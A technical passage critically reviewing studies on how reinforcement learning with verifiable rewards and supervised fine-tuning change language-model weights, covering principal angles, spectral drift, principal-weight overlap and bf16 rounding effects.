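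Nearly equal singular values are a worse problem because no such correction exists. Suppose the base matrix is a diagonal 3-by-3 matrix with entries 3, 1.01 and 1, and training adds 0.02 to the last entry, an update of 0.6% of the matrix's norm. The third axis now has the second-largest singular value, 1.02, so a rank-by-rank comparison shows the second and third directions each rotating by 90°, even though no direction has turned. Jin and colleagues (September 2025) give this kind of swap as a reason to compare whole subspaces.

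Principal angles do that. Suppose the top two output directions of $W_0$ are the first two coordinate axes, and training turns both by 45° within their own plane. The table of dot products between old and new directions is

$$U_{0,2}^\top U_{+,2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&-0.707\\0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are both 1, so both principal angles are 0°. Each vector has moved a long way, but together they still span the same plane.

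The choice of $k$ still matters. In the 3-by-3 example, the top-one subspace has an angle of 0°, while the top-two subspace has angles of 0° and 90°, because the swap crosses the cut between second and third place. The largest angle can therefore depend on a single pair of directions that happens to sit at the cut. (Wedin's theorem, the standard bound on such rotations, divides the size of the update by the gap between singular values at that point.)

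### Small angles after RLVR, larger ones after SFT

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues computed principal angles on the input and output sides for the same 8B, 1.5B and 14B models in which they measured drift. They plotted the top-$k$ angles for an example layer and the largest angle for every layer. The rotation was consistently small after RLVR and substantially larger after SFT, though the paper shows this as curves and gives no summary figure in degrees. The top subspaces also rotated only slightly in the agents trained with reinforcement learning and in the two Llama models tuned with DPO and SimPO.

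An appendix to *ISO* compares the directions rank by rank after correcting their signs. Under RLVR, the average angle between matched directions stays small and varies smoothly with rank. Under SFT, many matched directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues use this comparison only as a sanity check, which is sensible given the problem with swaps. Unrelated directions are also close to perpendicular, so an angle near 90° may only mean that the matching failed.

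The size of the updates may explain some of this contrast, since angles grow in proportion to the update as long as they are small. In the 1.5B sequence, RLVR changed the weights by roughly 0.3% of their norm and SFT by 3% to 30%. If two updates of those sizes had random directions, the larger would rotate the principal directions 10 to 100 times as far.

Update size could also explain the rank-by-rank result. In a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix of random numbers whose typical entry has size $s$, the singular values run from nearly 0 to about $78s$, so neighboring values are about $0.05s$ apart on average. A random update the size of the RLVR one has a component of about $0.003s$ linking any two directions. This is far smaller than the gap, so each direction would turn by only a few degrees. For an update the size of the SFT one, the component is between $0.03s$ and $0.3s$. At the upper end, it is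 several times the gap, and neighboring directions would mix thoroughly.

This is a rough guide, because the leading singular values of trained weight matrices are usually further apart than those of random matrices. Still, one would expect large angles from SFT and small angles from RLVR even if neither method preferred some directions to others. Even the matched pair from Qwen3-14B-Base doesn't control for the size of the update. *ISO* settled a similar question for the singular values by supplying an isotropic reference, but there is no such reference yet for the angles.

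### A card game in which the curves coincide

Three months before *The Path Not Taken*, Jin and colleagues reported that SFT and reinforcement learning rotate the weights in almost the same way. In their card-game runs with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the principal-angle curves for the two methods coincided, starting at about 25° to 30° and rising smoothly toward 90°.

If that is right, SFT and reinforcement learning both rotate the weights by very large angles, and the contrast in *The Path Not Taken* does not hold in general. But the August paper is an unfinished draft that still contains its first author's to-do notes. It attributes the curves to the first layer's MLP up-projection and adds that other matrices and deeper layers follow the same trend. The September paper gives the same range of angles for the first layer's key matrix instead. There, Jin and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion,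 that one can't tell from these curves how the two rotation patterns differ.

The September paper also clarifies that both curves compare the trained weights with checkpoint 0, before any SFT. Reinforcement learning began from an SFT checkpoint, so its curve includes the rotation that SFT had already caused. If reinforcement learning had added only one more degree, the two curves would still look the same. The overlap in the card game therefore can't show that the reinforcement learning stage rotated the directions as much as SFT did. In the 8B sequence, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues measured RLVR from the weights that SFT had produced.

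Principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, whichever directions produce them, so a rising curve doesn't show whether strong directions turned less than weak ones. The August draft also misreads the curve in this respect. It attributes the angles of 25° to 30° to the leading singular vectors and the angles near 90° to the weakest, and its inference that training preserves the model's core features depends on that mistake.

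Both papers state that the calculation kept all the singular vectors. Llama's key matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so it has 1,024 singular directions on each side. On the output side, these span the entire space, so every angle must be 0°. On the input side, they span only a quarter of the dimensions, so the angles can be informative.

It helps to know what two completely unrelated subspaces would give. If each fills a fraction $\alpha$ of a large space, with $\alpha$ at most one half, random matrix theory puts their smallest angle very close to

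$$\theta_{\min}=\arccos\!\big(2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\big).$$

With $\alpha=1/4$, this is 30°. The up-projection measures 14,336 by 4,096, so its informative side is the output side, where $\alpha=2/7$ and the smallest angle is 25.4°. The sorted angles then rise to 90°, nearly in a straight line for most of the way. The smallest and largest angles match the published description for both of the matrices named. Any two comparisons of unrelated subspaces of these sizes would produce the same curve, which also explains the overlap.

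Training can replace the old subspace with an unrelated one only if the update is large relative to the trained matrix. If every direction in the new subspace is at least 25° from the old subspace, the update must be at least $\sin 25°$, or 42%, as large as the trained matrix, because any part of the new matrix that lies outside the old subspace has to come from the update.

The SFT run was far too small to cause that. It used a learning rate of 0.000001 and batches of 64, and the configuration for Llama lists 100,000 training examples, which makes about 1,560 steps in one pass. AdamW changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. Even if every step had moved a weight in the same direction, the total change would have been about 0.0016, or 8% of a typical entry of 0.02. The most likely explanation is a mismatch in the calculation, such as comparing matrices that don't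 correspond, so the curves shouldn't count as evidence about either kind of training.

An appendix to the September paper gives a more believable measurement of how far the input directions rotate for different values of $k$. Some rows of its table appear here.

| Directions kept ($k$) | Rotation in SFT | Rotation in reinforcement learning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00° | 0.27° |
| 8 | 0.00° | 0.68° |
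| 32 | 0.69° | 0.92° |
| 128 | 0.75° | 0.96° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 1.00° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 1.03° |

These numbers can't come from the same matrix and run as the curves that start at 25° to 30°. Keeping more directions can only lower the smallest principal angle or leave it unchanged, because the larger subspaces contain the smaller ones. If the top direction has rotated by less than a degree, the full curve must also start below one degree. The appendix doesn't name the model or the matrix, so both results could be correct, but the August draft claimed the same trend everywhere.

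According to the table's caption, all the angles are relative to the base model, but the column heading for reinforcement learning suggests a comparison with the SFT checkpoint. The heading is more likely to be right, because otherwise reinforcement learning would have had to undo nearly all of the 13.9° rotation from SFT in the last row. The jump in that row may come from very weak directions. The key and value matrices of Qwen-2.5-7B have 512 rows, so if the table is for one of them, $k=512$ includes even the directions with the smallest singular values, which rotate most easily. The zeros are probably due to rounding, because single-precision arithmetic can't distinguish the cosine of an angle below about 0.01° from 1.

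Taken at face value, the table shows that neither stage turned the top 384 directions by more than about one degree, and that reinforcement learning turned them slightly more than SFT did. That is the reverse of the order in *The Path Not Taken*. One unnamed matrix is thin evidence, but the result is plausible for a short SFT run on one narrow task, and it suggests that large rotation is not an inevitable effect of SFT. (Jin and colleagues' main argument about rotation rests on separate experiments, in which they put old directions back into trained matrices, and so doesn't depend on these angles.)

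### Rebuilding the trained matrix from old subspaces

In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues asked how closely they could reconstruct the trained matrix while keeping part of the earlier matrix fixed. If reinforcement learning only recombines directions that the model already uses strongly, they should be able to reproduce the trained matrix without changing the old principal subspaces.

The test first cuts both matrices down to their top $r$ singular directions, with $r$ equal to 90% of the total. Call the results $W_0^{(r)}$ and $W_+^{(r)}$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the old output subspace and $Q$ the projection onto the old input subspace. The best reconstruction under each restriction is then:

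- $PW_+^{(r)}Q$ if both old subspaces must stay;
- $PW_+^{(r)}$ if only the output subspace must stay;
- $W_+^{(r)}Q$ if only the input subspace must stay;
- the trained directions combined with the old singular values if only the spectrum must stay.

The score is the part of the change that the best reconstruction $\widehat W$ fails to reproduce:

$$u=\frac{\|W_+^{(r)}-\widehat W\|_F}{\|W_+^{(r)}-W_0^{(r)}\|_F}.$$

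A score of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction is no closer to the trained matrix than the untrained matrix was. The first three restrictions are loose because they allow any change inside the retained subspaces, including changes to the singular values. Dropping some directions is essential, because keeping them all would make the first three scores 0 for a square matrix, whatever training had done.

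The test case was Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. Reinforcement learning trained it first on spatial reasoning and then on controlling a robot to manipulate objects. Over both stages, keeping the old input and output subspaces left a median of 87% of the weight change unexplained. Keeping only the output subspace left 45%, and keeping only the input subspace left 42%. Keeping the singular values while both sets of directions moved left 1.8%. The pattern was the same in the second stage alone, which started from weights already trained with reinforcement learning.

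The matrices must differ greatly in ways the medians don't show. For any single matrix, the squared score for keeping both subspaces can't exceed the sum of the other two squared scores. A matrix with scores of 45% and 42% could therefore reach at most 62% with both subspaces kept, well below 87%. The matrices' different shapes are a likely reason. In a matrix with many more rows than columns, the output subspace fills only a small part of its space and has far more room to move than the input subspace. The reverse is true in a wide matrix, and the medians for one-sided restrictions combine both cases.

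Zhu and colleagues give no random baseline for these scores, but it is possible to estimate one. To first order, a small update can change the truncated matrix inside both old subspaces, or with one side inside and the other outside. For a random update to a matrix with $d_\text{out}$ rows and $d_\text{in}$ columns, counting the coordinates of each kind gives

$$u_\text{both}\gtrsim\sqrt{1-\frac{r}{d_\text{out}+d_\text{in}-r}}.$$

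The formula gives 43% for a square matrix and 92% for a matrix of 1,536 by 8,960, the shape of the MLP matrices in the 1.5B model. Both figures would be higher if the singular values at the cutoff were nearly equal, so a median of 87% is unremarkable for a mixture of shapes. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the top 20% of directions, the median rose to 99%, but the formula gives 94% and 98% for the two shapes.

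The score of 1.8% is also close to chance. It is the drift relative to the update, $\rho_\Sigma$, computed for the truncated matrices. A random update would leave about 2.4% unexplained in a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix and about 1% in a matrix of the MLP shape. Zhu and colleagues caution that the restrictions leave different amounts of freedom, so ranking the scores does not fairly compare the models of training.

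The test rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning only recombines the strong directions within their old subspaces. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning favors new directions, because a random update would also extend outside the old subspaces. Every stage in the test used reinforcement learning, so the test can't show how it compares with SFT.

### Small angles, and an update made of rotation

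*The Path Not Taken* reports that RLVR hardly rotates the principal subspaces, while *ISO* reports that RLVR works by moving the singular directions. These findings are compatible because the papers measure change relative to different things. *The Path Not Taken* measures the angle between the old and new directions, whereas the reconstruction score in *ISO* compares one part of the update with the whole update.

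The 2-by-2 example from earlier shows how much the two can differ. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turned the directions by 2.9°. Adding 0.0001 instead turns them by 0.0029°, too little to see on a plot. Yet the singular values change by only 0.005% of the update's size, so almost all of the update is rotation.

The long 1.5B run is similar. Its pooled drift in singular values was 3% of the size of the update, or about 0.1% when both are squared. Almost all the rest of the squared update turned singular directions. But the update was so small that directions with well-separated singular values needn't have turned far.

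SFT can produce a larger rotation than RLVR even when rotation makes up a much smaller share of its update. In the attention output matrices of the SFT model from Qwen2.5-14B, about 94% of the update's squared size went into the singular values and only 6% into rotation. But the update was so large that its rotational part still amounted to roughly 10% of the base norm, some 300 times the size of the entire RLVR update from the same base (about 0.03%).

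## Whether reward training avoids the principal weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, whereas SFT changes nearly all of them. Zhu and colleagues then asked where in each matrix the changed weights lie, which led to the claim that RLVR avoids the principal weights.

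### Principal, small and visibly changed weights

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced principal weights in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* to identify a small set of weights worth training in SFT. They compute the best rank-$k$ approximation $W_0^{(k)}$ of a weight matrix $W_0$ and rank all positions by the absolute value of the entries of $W_0^{(k)}$. The highest-ranked fraction $\alpha$ of positions is the principal mask, and the entries of $W_0$ at those positions are the principal weights.

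A principal weight need not be a large weight. Take

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 4, 3 and 0. The rank-one approximation keeps the four 2s and drops the 3, so the largest entry in the matrix is not principal.

Liu and colleagues tested how much these weights matter by adding random noise of size 0.01 to them in LLaMA-2-7B. The model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The probability it gave to "Spain" after the words "Madrid is located in the country of" fell to zero as they added noise to more of the principal weights. The same noise on weights chosen by other criteria did little harm. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the principal weights as a stand-in for high-curvature directions, along which a small change raises the loss steeply. Measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for models that write long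 chains of reasoning.

They compare the principal mask with two others. The low-magnitude mask holds the fraction $\alpha$ of entries that are smallest in $W_0$ itself. The update mask $M$ holds the entries whose value in bf16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually store these models, differs before and after training. The overlap between a reference mask $M_\bullet$ and the update mask is

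$$\text{Overlap}(M_\bullet,M)=\frac{|M_\bullet\cap M|}{|M|},$$

the share of changed weights that fall inside the reference mask. Changes at random positions would give an overlap of about $\alpha$.

In layer after layer, the weights that RLVR changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance, and with the small weights more. Much of the remaining overlap with the principal mask came from weights that were both principal and small in $W_0$. When Zhu and colleagues removed those weights from the mask, the overlap dropped further, though some drop is automatic because a smaller mask catches fewer changes. They give the results as plots by layer, without summary numbers.

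Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. Small weights made up 73.5% of the visible changes in RLVR and 31.9% in SFT, compared with 30% expected by chance. The overlap between RLVR's visible changes and the principal weights was below 30%. The paper's appendix gives the mask size as 50% rather than 30%, but that can't be right for these figures. SFT changed about 93% of the entries, so its overlap with a mask covering half of all entries would have been more than 40%.

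### Why small weights change more visibly

The numbers that bf16 can store are further apart at larger magnitudes. Near 0.02 the gap between neighboring values is about 0.000122, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them must change by half that gap, 0.000061, to round to the next. Near 0.001 a change of 0.0000038 is enough.

At the learning rate in Zhu and colleagues' own RLVR runs, AdamW typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.001 needs 4.

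Real steps vary in direction. Suppose that each weight moves up or down by 0.000001 at random, 1,000 times. It would typically end up about $\sqrt{1000}$ steps, or 0.000032, from where it started. About 90% of the weights at 0.001 would show a change, but only about 5% of those at 0.02. Training would therefore appear to avoid the large weights, even though it moved all the weights by the same typical amount.

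These sizes are realistic. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step of reinforcement learning, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero.

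The weight changes in one GRPO run on Qwen3-30B-A3B were sparse because of rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted the changes in several number formats. After a typical step, 99.5% of the 32-bit weights had changed. When the weights were rounded to 16 bits, only 2.4% had changed in fp16 and 0.6% in bf16, which has coarser spacing. In an 8-bit format, 0.07% had changed.

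### What an even update would look like

Could rounding account for the whole overlap with small weights? A simple model gives an estimate. Let the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, and let training shift every weight by a random amount from a second bell curve, whatever the weight's size. A change becomes visible when the shift exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight. (In bf16 the fraction actually varies between about 0.2% and 0.4%.)

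In standard units, the condition is $|z'|>r|z|$, where $z$ stands for the weight, $z'$ for the shift, and $r$ for the height of the threshold relative to the typical shift. The share of entries that visibly change is then

$$d=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

The measured share $d$ determines $r$, so the model has no free parameters. The table applies the model to the results from Shen and colleagues. They also studied on-policy distillation, in which a language model writes its own answers and a stronger one guides it token by token, without a reward from a checker.

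| Training | Entries visibly changed | Share of changes in the smallest 30% of weights, measured | Same share for an even update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| RLVR | 27.8% | 73.5% | 74.7% |

The even update comes within about one percentage point in all three cases. The overlap also rises if training shifts large and small weights alike and fewer of the shifts clear the threshold, though Shen and colleagues interpret the rise as growing selectivity. The training settings support the first explanation. The SFT run lasted about 5,400 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while the RLVR run lasted about 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate.

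Zhu and colleagues partly accept this for small weights, whose high overlap they attribute to how easily tiny updates change them. Their argument for a preference in RLVR therefore depends mainly on the principal weights.

### Principal weights of the same size

Rounding can lower the overlap with principal weights only if those weights tend to be large, and the connection between the two properties is loose. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the smallest fifth of the raw weights in Qwen3-8B with the smallest fifth of the entries in its low-rank approximation. The two sets shared 4.55% of all positions, barely more than the 4% expected by chance.

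Still, principal weights are less often small than other weights. For an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues built a principal mask with 50% of the weights and a low-magnitude mask with 58.6%. Weights that were low-magnitude, non-principal or both made up 74.0% of the total. These figures imply that 48% of the principal weights had low magnitude, compared with 69% of the others.

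That difference is enough to produce some apparent avoidance. In the five public RLVR models Zhu and colleagues list for this base, about 55% of the weights visibly changed on average. At that density, an even update would put roughly 45% of its visible changes on the principal half of the weights. The true figure may be lower, because this estimate only divides the weights into small and large, and principal weights may also be larger than others within each group.

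A below-chance overlap is therefore weak evidence that RLVR avoids principal weights. The right comparison is between principal and non-principal weights of the same size. Zhu and colleagues came close to this by examining principal weights outside the low-magnitude mask, but they compared these with chance rather than with other large weights. If principal weights changed less often than equally large non-principal weights, rounding could not explain the difference.

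The matching claim that SFT targets principal weights is even weaker. When 92.7% of all entries change, the share of changed entries that fall inside a mask covering 30% of the entries must lie between 24.5% and 32.4%, so this measure could not show a strong preference. Liu and colleagues found that SFT works well when it trains only the top 5% of principal weights. But this restricted training altered the leading directions much more than ordinary SFT did, which suggests that ordinary SFT does not concentrate on those weights.

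### The reply about 32-bit training

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, because VeRL, their training software, keeps the optimizer's running averages and the sums of gradients in 32 bits. They think the optimizer must also have a consistent bias toward certain regions.

The reply works against one version of the objection. If the weights were stored only in bf16, rounding would erase each step of 0.000001 on a weight of 0.02, and even 61 steps in the same direction would leave the weight unchanged. A 32-bit master copy of the weights lets those steps add up.

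32-bit accumulation doesn't remove the threshold, though. The bf16 copy of a weight still changes only when the master copy passes the midpoint between two storable values, and the update mask compares bf16 values. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B with 32-bit master weights and a learning rate of 0.000001. Only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights changed per step, and the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master. So with 32-bit accumulation, changes to large weights become visible late and are still harder to see than changes to small ones.

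The update mask can also miss changes that are too small to appear in bf16 but have large effects on behavior. Gao and Gao found that a single optimizer step on 64 logic puzzles raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the model ran with its 32-bit weights. When the weights were rounded to bf16, accuracy stayed at 19% through three steps.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. They take this as evidence that sparsity is a surface effect of a deeper bias. But the result is equally consistent with an update spread evenly across the weights, because larger steps carry more weights over the threshold.

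### Five runs that change similar positions

Zhu and colleagues also reply that different runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five RLVR models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different datasets and algorithms. For each pair, they computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of positions changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. In the query matrix of the 13th block, the overlap averaged 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. That chance level corresponds to each run changing about 60% of the entries. At an overlap of 0.58, a weight that changed in one run had a 73% probability of having changed in another.

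Agreement between runs doesn't exclude rounding as the cause, because all five runs started from the same weights. Whatever the dataset, the same small weights are the easiest to change visibly. The even-update model shows how much agreement this produces. If two runs shift the weights independently of each other, the share of entries that visibly change in both is

$$2d-1+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right).$$

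With $d$ taken from the chance levels that Zhu and colleagues report, the model gives the last column below.

| Matrix in the 13th block | Measured Jaccard overlap | Random positions | Even update after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 0.55 |
| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 0.54 |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 0.57 |
| Attention output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 0.52 |
| MLP up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.56 |
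| MLP gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 0.55 |
| MLP down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 0.56 |

Rounding reproduces roughly four fifths of the agreement above chance. The rest could come from a real preference that the runs share, or from details that the rounding model leaves out, such as rows with unusually small weights.

An earlier comparison gives a similar result. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, against 36.7% by chance. The even-update model gives 63%. (They ignored differences below 0.00001, so their test treats the smallest weights slightly differently.)

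The same weights also tend to change repeatedly within a single run. Hu and colleagues found that about half of the bf16 weights that changed in one step had also changed in the previous step, although a typical step changes only 0.6% of the weights. They describe these weights as a persistent "hot" subspace. Small weights would change repeatedly for the reason already given, and a weight close to the midpoint between two stored values can flip back and forth between them.

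The best evidence that something besides weight size affects which weights change is that the changes form stripes. When Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs changed each position, the stripes ran along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. They appeared within attention heads as well as between them. In a separate run, the same peaks appeared after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates, while the total number of changed weights kept growing. Llama and Mistral models also had stripes.

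A stripe may mark a row whose weights are small, or one whose gradients keep pointing the same way, so that its steps add up instead of canceling. The second would be a real bias in the training. Plotting the average weight size of each row next to the stripes would help distinguish these explanations.

Runs agree less when researchers rank changes by strength. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) took models trained by reinforcement learning in different domains and selected the 10% of MLP neurons that had changed most in each layer. It reports average Jaccard overlaps below 0.19 for every pair of domains, compared with about 0.05 by chance, so any two domains shared at most about a third of their most-changed neurons on average. Neurons and single weights aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the shared visible positions may not be where all reward training makes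 its main changes.

### Scrambling the coordinates

Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the cause directly. They altered Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that left its outputs unchanged, trained it with RLVR, and checked whether the visible changes still occurred at the same positions.

One alteration rotates the coordinates inside each attention head. The value matrix produces vectors that the attention output matrix later reads, so a rotation applied to one can be undone by the other. If $C$ holds the values that a head has gathered, the head's contribution to the output is $CW_O^\top$. Rotating the value matrix replaces $C$ with $CR$, and replacing $W_O$ with $W_OR$ gives

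$$CR\,(W_OR)^\top=CRR^\top W_O^\top=CW_O^\top,$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity for any rotation. The other alteration shuffles the order of the heads consistently across the query, key, value and output matrices. Layer 20 received both alterations, and layer 25 only the rotation.

Zhu and colleagues compared an ordinary run with a second ordinary run and with a run on the altered model. The overlap between the weight positions that the runs changed fell to about chance in the altered layers but stayed high in all the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

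The result rules out the possibility that the pattern depends only on a matrix's shape and its place in the network, since the alterations changed neither. But "geometry" is too broad a word for what the test shows. Rotations don't change singular values, so the spectrum stayed the same, yet the overlap collapsed. The positions of the visible changes therefore depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written, and the test gives no evidence that they depend on the spectrum.

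Training would lose its overlap under this test even if it had the same effect on the network. If plain gradient descent changes the original matrix by $\Delta W$, it changes the rotated matrix by $\Delta W\,R$. Both updates change the model's behavior in the same way, but their large entries are in different places. Shuffling the heads is a clearer example, because it moves each head's weights to new positions, so the same update to those weights appears in different positions too.

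The rounding explanation also predicts the collapse. If two neighboring weights are 0.001 and 0.02, rotating their coordinates by 45° turns them into about 0.015 and 0.013, up to sign. Before the rotation, they needed 4 and 61 aligned steps to change visibly. Afterward, each needs about 31. The rotation has removed the small weight that would have changed first in every run.

One could separate these explanations by undoing the rotation on the 32-bit update and comparing the result with the update from an ordinary run. A close match would mean that training had followed the same directions in both runs and that only their coordinates had changed. The same 32-bit weights would also allow a better test of whether RLVR avoids the principal weights, because one could measure, without a rounding threshold, what share of the update's squared size falls on them. If the update were spread evenly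 over all the weights, that share would be $\alpha$. A clearly smaller share would be direct evidence that RLVR avoids the principal weights.

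## Why the two kinds of training differ

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues propose a Three-Gate Theory to explain the contrast. The first gate is sampling answers from the current model, which keeps each training step close to that model's behavior. The second is the geometry of the pretrained weights, which steers this small step away from the principal directions. The third is bf16 storage, which hides the smallest changes. The paper's proofs cover only part of the claim in its full title, that RLVR "provably" learns off the principals. Simpler differences between the two kinds of training, mainly the learning rate and the source of the training texts, could also produce much of the same pattern.

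### From a small change in behavior to a small rotation

The theory begins with the target that a reward gives the model. Suppose training maximizes the reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current model $\pi_\theta$. The best possible outcome is then

$$\tilde q_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the model's own distribution of answers with more weight on the rewarded ones. Let $\theta^+$ be the weights that fit this target as well as the architecture allows. Zhu and colleagues prove that

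$$\text{KL}[\pi_{\theta^+}\|\pi_\theta]\le(1+o(1))\,\text{KL}[\tilde q_\beta\|\pi_\theta].$$

The model therefore moves hardly any further than the distance to the target. The $o(1)$ error vanishes as the target gets closer, so the bound is reliable only for a nearby target.

With realistic settings, the target may not be very close to the current model. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The target then puts nearly all its probability on correct answers, and its KL divergence from the current model is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A real training step covers only a small fraction of the way to the target, and the learning rate largely determines that fraction.

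For runs without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues rely on clipping to bound the divergence. If every token's probability ratio stays between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, each token adds at most $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ to the divergence. For $\varepsilon=0.2$ that is 0.22 per token, or about 1,100 for a 5,000-token answer, which is far too loose to be useful. They add that the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ when steps are small, but the argument was meant to show that the steps are small, so it can't assume this. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that every ratio stays in range, because an update driven by other tokens can still push a token's ratio outside it.

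The next step goes from behavior to weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$\text{KL}[\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\|\pi_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of weight change. This response is the curvature of that direction. If the divergence is at most $K$, and every direction in the step has a curvature of at least $\mu$, then $\tfrac12\mu\|\Delta\|^2\le K$, and therefore

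$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

For the same small change in behavior, $K=0.0001$, the weights can move by at most 0.014 when $\mu=1$ but by up to 14 when $\mu=0.000001$. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with typical entries of 0.02 has a norm of about 82, so the first limit is negligible and the second is about a sixth of the norm.

Once the update to a matrix is known to be small, Wedin's theorem limits how far the principal subspaces can rotate. Let $\gamma_k=\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)$ be the gap between the last singular value inside the top-$k$ subspace and the first one outside it. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, the largest principal angle satisfies

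$$\sin\theta_{\max}\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. If this norm is 0.05 and the gap is 1, the sine is at most 0.05 and the angle at most 2.9°. If the gap is 0.01, the right-hand side is 5. A sine can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about the angle in that case. (The full theorem takes the gap between one matrix's $k$th singular value and the other's next one. That would loosen the first limit to 3.0°, and the difference matters only when the update is large compared with the gap.)

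Small gaps between neighboring singular values are common. For a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix of random numbers and a random update of 0.3% of its norm, roughly the size of the long RLVR run's update, $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is almost five times the average gap. Wedin's theorem could then limit the rotation only of subspaces that end at an unusually wide gap, which leaves out most of the spectrum. The leading singular values of trained matrices often have such gaps, so the theorem is most useful for small $k$.

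Related inequalities limit the change in each singular value to at most $\|\Delta W\|_2$, and the change in the sum of the top $k$ to at most $k\|\Delta W\|_2$. The last gate is the rounding threshold from the previous section, which affects only which changes are visible in the stored weights.

### What "provably" covers

Zhu and colleagues proved a conditional statement about a single training step. If the step changes the output distribution by at most $K$ and the curvature along the step is at least $\mu$, then the weights, the singular values and the well-separated principal subspaces can change only by limited amounts. They did not prove that the step points away from the principal directions.

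A limit on the size of an update does not restrict its direction. In the 2-by-2 example from the beginning, an update of 0.141 satisfies every inequality above whether it changes the principal weight or the other diagonal entry. Showing that small updates are also off-principal requires an additional argument about direction, and at this point Zhu and colleagues only remark that a limited KL divergence "naturally favors updates in low-curvature directions".

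An optimizer that maximized reward for a fixed KL divergence would divide the gradient by the curvature, and would therefore favor flat directions. But the RLVR runs used AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent typical size. This only loosely resembles dividing by the curvature, and it does not account for how weights interact.

The remark also holds only if principal directions have high curvature. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some support from the first attention layer of three Llama and Qwen models. There, the block that connects the leading input and output directions made up 5% of the coordinates but held about 20% of the squared size of the gradients. Averaged squared gradients are a standard estimate of the Fisher information, so the principal block seems more sensitive than average. But larger gradients also make it harder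 to explain why training would avoid the block, because plain gradient descent would put more of its update into the principal directions than a random update would. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues likewise found no sign that RLVR suppresses spectrum-changing updates more than a random direction would.

The assumption about curvature is also difficult to satisfy. In the scrambling test, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices together without changing the model's outputs, so the curvature along that combined change is zero. Their bound for a single matrix has the same problem, because it uses the curvature that remains after the other matrices are adjusted to compensate as much as possible. They avoid the problem by assuming a minimum curvature $\mu$ only on the "update subspace", the directions in which training moves the weights, but they don't measure it. If RLVR does tend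 to move weights in flat directions, $\mu$ is small there and the KL limit allows larger weight changes.

The limits on rotation and spectral drift apply equally to SFT updates. KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ for SFT too, so a sufficiently small SFT step also changes the model's behavior very little. The proof depends on on-policy training only through the distance to the target, which is better evidence of where a run is heading than of how long one step is.

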